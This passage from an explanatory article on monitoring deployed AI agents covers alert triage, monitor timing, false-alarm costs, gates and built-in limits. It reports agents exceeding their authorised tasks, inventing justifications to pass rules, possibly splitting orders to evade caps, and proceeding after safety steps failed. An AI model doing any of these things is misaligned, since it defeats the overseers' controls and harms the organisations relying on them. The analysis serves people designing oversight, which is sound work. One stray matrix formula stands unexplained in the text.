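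The study also tested triage, the sorting of findings by urgency. Findings were sorted into four severity levels from a US military safety standard, with "critical" ones sent to a person and "marginal" ones tracked by software. This left 243 findings for people to investigate, a 43-fold reduction. The reduction is weak evidence of how well the triage works, because each monitor had a suggested severity before the runs began. Of the 243 findings, 220 came from the simulator fault. The other 23 were runs whose extracted data were more than two standard deviations below average in completeness. If the values were normally distributed, about five of 220 runs would fall that low by chance.

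More seriously, the triage rated the invoice defect as marginal. All 10,057 findings about it went to automatic tracking without human review, although the defect was one of the main reasons the system could not do its job. Someone should see such a defect at least once. A simple additional rule would send a person a single summary whenever the same finding appears in every run.

Boston and colleagues recommend that companies start monitoring early, because the first defects it finds are the most important to fix. They expect monitors to become useful for detecting individual errors once a company has repaired those defects, but they tested only the early stage. Four of the five authors work at Reins AI, which has also published a paper on the reliability and repair of agents. An independent test on a real system, before and after repairs, would make the recommendation more convincing.

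### Evidence of drift in deployed agents

Little is known about how often deployed agents drift. The most specific figures come from *Agent Drift* (2026), which simulated 847 workflows. Its drift score, where lower values mean more drift, fell below the chosen threshold after a median of 73 interactions. The decline accelerated from 0.08 points per 50 interactions at the start to 0.19 between interactions 300 and 400. By 500 interactions, drift had affected 53.2% of the simulated financial analysis systems and 31.8% of the enterprise automation systems.

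Like Fernandez's simulation, these figures are a reason for an office to measure its own agents, but they don't show how soon those agents will change.

*Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (2026) includes data from ordinary use, but one of its data sets consists of a single author's private conversations with deployed assistants. The text of those conversations is not public, so other researchers cannot check the measurements against it. One person's conversations are also weak evidence about agents that place orders or change records. Companies that run such agents could provide better evidence by repeating a fixed set of tasks every month and publishing the results, along with the dates of any changes to the model or prompt.

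## When the monitor acts, and what false alarms cost

If a chart detects a rise in bolt prices only after nine orders, the money for those orders is already spent. A gate can stop an order before it goes out, but every order then has to wait to be checked. The office therefore has to choose when each monitor acts.

| When the monitor acts | What it can still prevent | Delay for the agent | Effect of a false alarm |
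|---|---|---|---|
| Before the commit | The action itself | Every checked action waits | Good work stops |
| During the run, after the commit | The remaining steps | None, if the monitor runs alongside | Someone investigates, and the run may pause |
| After the run | The same mistake in later runs | None | Someone investigates |

An audit after the run can also limit a loss, for instance if the supplier takes the bolts back.

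The wait before a commit matters most when the monitor is a language model. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) measured 0.51 to 0.85 seconds per verdict, depending on how much of the trace the model read. At 0.71 seconds a step, the monitor adds almost two and a half minutes to a run of 200 steps.

Simpler monitors can follow a run with almost no delay. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes one that needs less than a millisecond per step. When it flags a run, the software reruns the agent from the last step at which it gathered facts. This recovered 45% of failures, compared with 16% for a control that only resampled, and raised task success from 52% to 73%. The system caught all seven runs in which the agent silently gave up, but only one of three in which it made something up. Detecting wrong values that look plausible requires an outside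 reference. In the office, going back a few steps would help while the agent is still comparing suppliers, but not after it has placed the order.

### How early detectors fire

Two monitors can detect the same number of bad runs and still prevent very different amounts of harm. Felicia and colleagues measured this on runs in which a coding agent goes beyond its authorised task, for example by deleting a database. Let s_r be the first harmful step and s_d the step at which the monitor first raises an alarm. They define three measures:

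- The early intervention rate is the share of detected harmful runs in which s_r ≤ s_d ≤ s_r + 3.
- The intervention gap is the average of s_d − s_r over the detected harmful runs.
- "Tokens saved" is the share of the text from step s_r onwards that never takes effect because of the alarm. It excludes alarms that come before s_r.

The test used 108 harmful runs and 108 clean runs of the same tasks. Each monitor read a proposed step before it took effect, without access to later steps. An alarm before s_r did not count as early detection, because the agent had not yet done anything wrong.

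| Monitor | Harmful runs detected | Clean runs flagged | Early intervention rate | Average gap in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 847 text patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% | 0.23 | −5.0 |
| 23 categories of constraints | 24.1% | 25.0% | 0.08 | −5.3 |
| Language model (GPT-4.1-mini) | 95.4% | 5.6% | 0.89 | −0.4 |
| Patterns first, language model if unsure | 75.9% | 44.4% | 0.40 | −2.7 |

The text patterns detected most of the harmful runs, but their alarms came five steps too soon on average. Their early intervention rate was about the same as the 0.24 expected from an alarm at a random step. The language model usually raised its alarm at the first harmful step, and its timely alarms saved 91.2% of the tokens.

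Felicia and colleagues' conclusion that pattern-based monitors are unsuited to real-time use is too broad. Their patterns were general security rules, many of which matched text that also appears in harmless code. A gate with a $5,000 cap checks an order's total, so it cannot fire several steps before the agent proposes an order.

The early intervention rate also overstates a monitor's performance on actions that nobody can undo, because it counts an alarm three steps after the harm as early. If the harmful step is an order to a supplier, an alarm one step later is too late.

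The language model did much worse on a larger set of 1,278 runs. It detected 62% of the harmful runs, flagged 36.4% of the clean ones and had an early intervention rate of 0.59. The researchers consider the smaller set fairer because they had developed the text patterns on the same templates that produced the larger one. This overlap explains why the patterns raised fewer false alarms on the larger set, but not why the language model raised so many more. Language models wrote all of the runs, so the 5.6% false-alarm rate may not hold for an office's own traces.

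### Nine real alerts among a thousand

Suppose the office's agents take 100,000 actions a day and 10 of them are bad. A monitor detects 90% of the bad actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of the good ones. Each day it produces

0.90 × 10 = 9 real alerts and 0.01 × 99,990 ≈ 1,000 false ones.

Only 9 of the 1,009 alerts (0.9%) are real. Perfect detection would add one real alert, while halving the false-alarm rate would remove 500 false ones. For half of the alerts to be real, the monitor could raise a false alarm on only about one good action in 11,000.

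The share of correct alerts also depends on how common failures are. In one test in *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026), 85.9% of a monitor's alarms about coding agents were correct. This was only 1.02 times the share of all runs that failed, so an alarm added almost no information.

Designers can usually trade false alarms against missed failures. At a strict setting, a monitor in the same work raised no false alarms but caught only 11.3% of failures. At a looser setting it caught 85.2%, and 86.4% of its alarms were correct. The strict setting suits a monitor that stops agents automatically, and the looser one suits one that alerts a person. *Learn then Bet* (2026) makes this choice explicit with an error budget, which sets how many false interventions the operator accepts in exchange for more detection.

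If each alert takes three minutes to review, 1,009 alerts a day take about 50 hours. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Tech Policy Press) that security teams already receive thousands of alerts a day, that 71% of their members experience burnout, and that they routinely miss critical signals. Reviewing an agent's decision can take more expertise than sorting security alerts. When a bank's agent rejects a new client, for example, the reviewer has to decide whether the decision was defensible or discriminatory.

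False alarms cause a different problem when the monitor blocks actions itself. If it wrongly blocks 0.1% of good actions, the chance of at least one false block in a run of 200 steps is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18.

A monitor that wrongly blocks 0.1% of good actions would interrupt about 18% of runs with 200 checked actions. At the 0.4% false-alarm rate that Anthropic measured for auto mode, it would interrupt 55% of them. Such frequent interruptions are a good reason to return the agent to its task after a block instead of ending the run. To interrupt only 1% of these runs, the monitor could wrongly block no more than about one good action in 20,000.

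The calculation assumes that false blocks are independent. In practice they may cluster, as with the airline baggage gate that was wrong 40 times out of 42. If they do, fewer runs are interrupted, but those runs may hit the same false block repeatedly.

### How much checking an action needs

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* bases the amount of checking on the stakes of an action, its reversibility, and the agent's "affordances", meaning what its design allows it to do. The stakes are low when an agent summarises a document and high when it handles sensitive financial data. Payments, deletions and sent messages count as irreversible. An agent that chooses its own tools and keeps a memory between sessions has more ways to fail than one that follows a fixed procedure.

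A rough cost comparison puts these factors to work. Let p be the share of actions that are bad, d the share of those that the monitor catches in time, and L the average loss from one of them. Let c be the cost of running the check once, a the share of actions that raise an alert, and r the cost of reviewing an alert. The check pays for itself if

p × d × L > c + a × r.

Stakes and reversibility determine L, and the agent's affordances influence p. (The formula is a simplification and not part of Partnership on AI's framework.)

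In the example with 1,009 alerts, suppose a review costs $2 and the check costs almost nothing. The office then spends about $2,000 a day on reviews. If every bad action is a final order for $4,800, the nine real alerts can save up to $43,200, so the monitor is worth having even though 99% of its alerts are false. If the supplier accepts returns and each mistake costs only $50, the real alerts save up to $450, and the office would do better with an occasional audit.

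These savings depend on reviewers still paying attention after hundreds of false alerts. Anthropic's paid testers blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If reviewers recognised real alerts at the same rate, the savings on final orders would fall to about $5,900.

For the purchasing office, the three factors suggest checks like these:

| Action | Stakes and reversibility | Check |
|---|---|---|
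| Search the catalogue | Low, nothing to undo | Log only |
| Draft an order | Low, easy to undo | Audit a sample |
| Order $200 of standard bolts | Low, returns possible | Gate and ledger, then a daily audit |
| Order $4,800 of custom parts | High, no returns | Gate, ledger and supervisor before the commit |
| Change a supplier's bank details | High, payments hard to recover | Approval by a person |

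Srikumar and Nguyen also recommend matching monitoring to risk. They say companies now decide what to monitor based on engineering budgets, and compare this to a hospital that chooses which patients to monitor based on the price of the sensors.

Logging is also difficult. In their example, a bank uses agents to check the identity and credit history of new clients. Keeping and processing every model call, reasoning step and message between agents becomes impractical, and several companies hold parts of the data. Partnership on AI reports in *The Observability Gap in AI Agents* that current agent frameworks do not consistently generate the records companies need for monitoring.

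As one precedent, Srikumar and Nguyen cite network security, where companies log perhaps one data packet in 1,000. Such sampling shows what is typical but rarely finds a rare mistake. With 10 bad actions a day, a one-in-1,000 sample would include one on only about 1% of days. A running total also needs every order. The office could therefore keep a sample of its agents' reasoning text, but it should record all their purchases.

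Another way to save money is to run a cheap check on everything and an expensive one only on what the first one flags. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, Anthropic used this method to cut the extra computation for its "constitutional classifiers", which look for policy violations in model outputs, from 23% to about 1%.

In the combined monitor in *StepShield*, text patterns decided 74.2% of steps without the language model, which cut the cost of 1,000 steps from about 30 cents to 8 cents. But the patterns could also raise an alarm by themselves, and the share of clean runs flagged rose from 5.6% to 44.4%. At about 13 steps per run, that is roughly 30 extra false alarms for every 22 cents saved. A better design would let the patterns clear an action but require the language model to confirm every alarm.

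### What a wider window costs

A monitor's window is the set of actions it checks together. A wider window can reveal an early payment, an overspent budget or a slow rise in prices, none of which is visible in a single action, but it also requires more data. To check one order, the monitor may need only the call and the current records. To check a team of agents, it needs all of their logs, and to detect drift, it needs weeks of prices and a reliable baseline.

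Verdicts also come later. The delay is harmless when the monitor keeps a running total, because it can still stop the order that would break the monthly limit, but it is harmful when the monitor is checking for a slow price rise.

The judgement becomes harder too, because a wider window contains more coincidences. A run of 200 actions has 19,900 pairs of actions. If a monitor looks for suspicious pairs instead of single actions, even a very small error rate per pair can produce many false alarms. A precise rule avoids most of them by specifying the pairs that matter, such as a delivery and the payment for it.

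Felicia and colleagues tested different windows on the larger set of runs. The language model's early intervention rate was 0.52 when it saw only the current step, 0.59 when it also saw the five preceding steps, and 0.55 when it saw the whole history. They suggest that irrelevant early steps distracted the model. The drop from 0.59 to 0.55 is small, and the runs averaged only about 13 steps. A short window would also miss a stock record that the agent read fifteen steps before it placed an order.

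Looking at more steps at once can reduce false alarms. *AgentTether* (2026), a system that keeps agents on their task, averages its scores over recent steps so that a single exploratory step does not trigger an intervention. Averaging also slows the response to a single bad step, so it suits an agent that is wandering from its task better than one that is about to make a payment.

### Where to place a limited number of checks

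If an office cannot monitor every output, it has to choose which ones to read. In *AgentSoV*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) adapt a method from manufacturing, where engineers model how an error at one station spreads down the production line. They divide a run into stages, such as finding information, reasoning and answering. Each stage has a hidden state, which is the sum of what carries over from the previous stage, the effect of the information supplied to the stage, the effect of any new error, and random noise. The monitor cannot observe this state directly and has only a noisy measurement based on the stage's output.

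In the simplest case, the state is a single number that the measurement shows directly. If every stage passes on a share f of what it receives, an error of size e appears m stages later as

fᵐ × e.

C_l F_l F_{l−1} … F_{k+1} H_k z_k.

In the full model, states and errors are lists of numbers, and matrices fitted to past runs replace f. The matrices can differ from stage to stage, so the model can also represent a stage that corrects an earlier mistake.

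When the number of checks is limited, the method chooses the stages that together reveal the most about possible errors, compared with normal variation. An output that shows the same errors as another adds little. Suppose one agent looks up stock levels and another decides what to order. The final order alone may not show which agent made a mistake. Checking the first agent's output as well shows which one did, while checking a second copy of the order would not help.

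The researchers tested whether the selected outputs were enough to locate the step where a failed run first went wrong. On runs from Magentic-One, a team of agents led by an orchestrator, observing 10% of the stages worked as well as observing all of them. On BFCL, where an agent makes a chain of tool calls, the method needed much broader coverage. On a third set, AEGIS, accuracy improved when the researchers left out the outputs of either of two agents, so more monitoring can make a diagnosis worse.

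The 10% result supports only limited conclusions, because even with all the outputs the method found the exact step in only 39.3% of failed Magentic-One runs. AgentSoV also diagnoses runs after they end, and the output that best explains a failure may appear only after the commit. An office that wants to prevent losses should first put a check before every irreversible action, then use a method like this to decide where to put other checks.

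### How monitors change what agents do

When a monitor blocks an agent's action, it changes what the agent does next. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LEANGUARD*, using a gate whose rules they wrote in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. They ran five small and medium-sized Qwen models on τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Reddy and colleagues also used.

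| Arrangement | Task success | Blocked calls | Blocked actions later completed properly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 72.7% | none | none |
| Refusal without a reason | 68.9% | 983 | 5.5% |
| Refusal with the broken rule and a hint | 70.9% | 719 | 9.1% |

When a refusal came without a reason, agents often tried the same call again. One model's 271 blocked calls covered only 141 different actions. Giving reasons reduced this repetition and helped agents meet missing requirements, such as asking the customer to confirm. Even with reasons, more than 90% of the blocked actions never went through, although the rules forbade some of them whatever the agent did. The difference in task success between refusals with and without reasons could be due to chance.

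In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) also tell the agent which permitted action would move its task forward. They found that agents without this system often invented the "urgent reason" that the travel rules require for business class, then tried to book it. If a rule depends on a fact that the agent supplies, that fact may be false, so the gate should take the reason from the employee's request.

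A cap can also change the size of orders. Sankar and colleagues give the example of an account that has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget. If an agent proposes to spend 70 more, their software can suggest 40 instead, provided the task allows a smaller amount. An agent could also adjust order sizes to get around a cap on each order. If the gate rejects a $6,000 order because of the $5,000 cap, the agent might place two orders of $3,000. This is an inference from how agents respond to rejections, since none of these experiments counted split orders. An office can test for it by looking for several orders of the same item shortly after a rejection.

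Requests for repair can start a loop, as when the two agents in *Bounded Loops* kept restoring each other's allowances. Several systems therefore limit retries. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, allows a fixed number of retries. The guardrails in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) permanently block a call after a set number of failed corrections and send a person the full history. *AgentTether* also looks for repeated calls with identical arguments, which can reveal a loop before the retries run out.

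When a gate crashes or lacks data, Sankar and colleagues block the action, whereas Reddy and colleagues let it through. Sankar and colleagues' gate stopped 1,702 calls, 72 of them because of faults in the software that supplied it with facts rather than because the call broke a rule. An office that blocks payments in such cases needs a person who can approve urgent ones while the gate is down. It also has to make sure the agent cannot proceed by another route. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) made protective steps such as backups fail, and agents carried on without the protection in 41 of 249 runs.

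### Whether monitoring can be enough

Some researchers consider monitoring the wrong approach and want limits built into the way agents act. In *The Two Boundaries*, McCann (2026), who works at the company Mashin, compares everything a system can do with everything its rules cover. McCann considers any possible action the rules don't cover a risk, and calls rules about actions the system cannot take "theater". In the proposed architecture, an agent's code can only describe an intended action. A separate component checks the description and either performs the action or refuses. The agent has no other way to affect the world, so every action is checked.

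McCann supports this with a calculation. If a monitor covers 99% of the ways an agent can act, the chance that at least one of 100 independent actions escapes it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. For 1,000 actions, the chance is 99.996%.

The arithmetic is correct, but an action that escapes the monitor is usually harmless. If one action in 10,000 is bad, and bad actions are as likely as others to escape, the chance of a bad action escaping in a run of 100 steps is about one in 10,000. The arithmetic also assumes that each step escapes independently of the others, which is doubtful. An agent that always buys through the ordering system may never leave the monitored paths, while one that regularly uses a company card leaves them every time it does so.

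McCann also relies on Rice's theorem (1953), which shows that no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. This rules out a perfect test of an agent's code in advance, but a gate can still check whether a proposed order exceeds $5,000. McCann's design depends on checks of this kind, because it checks each described action instead of predicting what the code will do.

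The two sides are therefore closer than they appear. McCann calls a system a monitor only if it cannot block anything, so many of the gates and supervisors that companies use would count as built-in limits if the agent had no way around them. McCann also accepts that monitoring and other layers add value, that most existing agent frameworks would need a redesign, and that the architecture will enforce a bad rule as reliably as a good one.

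That last concession matters most for failures in which every output is within limits. In McCann's design, if two components are each "governed", so is their combination. This means only that all of their actions pass through the check, and the actions may still be unacceptable together. Twelve orders of $4,800 would each pass through it, and the office would still overspend unless someone had written a rule about the total.

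Strict limits can also prevent useful work. In a second benchmark, Sankar and colleagues let agents read data but not change anything. Success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the telecom tasks, which rarely require changes, success stayed at about 75%.

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that built-in limits assume a company can predict how its agents will fail, and that monitors are needed for the failures it cannot predict. The purchasing office could not list in advance every way to misread the request for outdoor bolts, but a supervisor might notice the mistake. The argument does not show that monitors catch such failures reliably or soon enough. In one of the article's examples, an agent at Meta exposed sensitive data for two hours before anyone caught it.

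A built-in limit can make a slow monitor more useful. Suppose the ledger allows at most $10,000 of purchases a day, and someone audits them every evening. Whatever mistake the agents make, they can commit no more than $10,000 through the ordering system before the audit. Without the limit, the loss by then could be any size.
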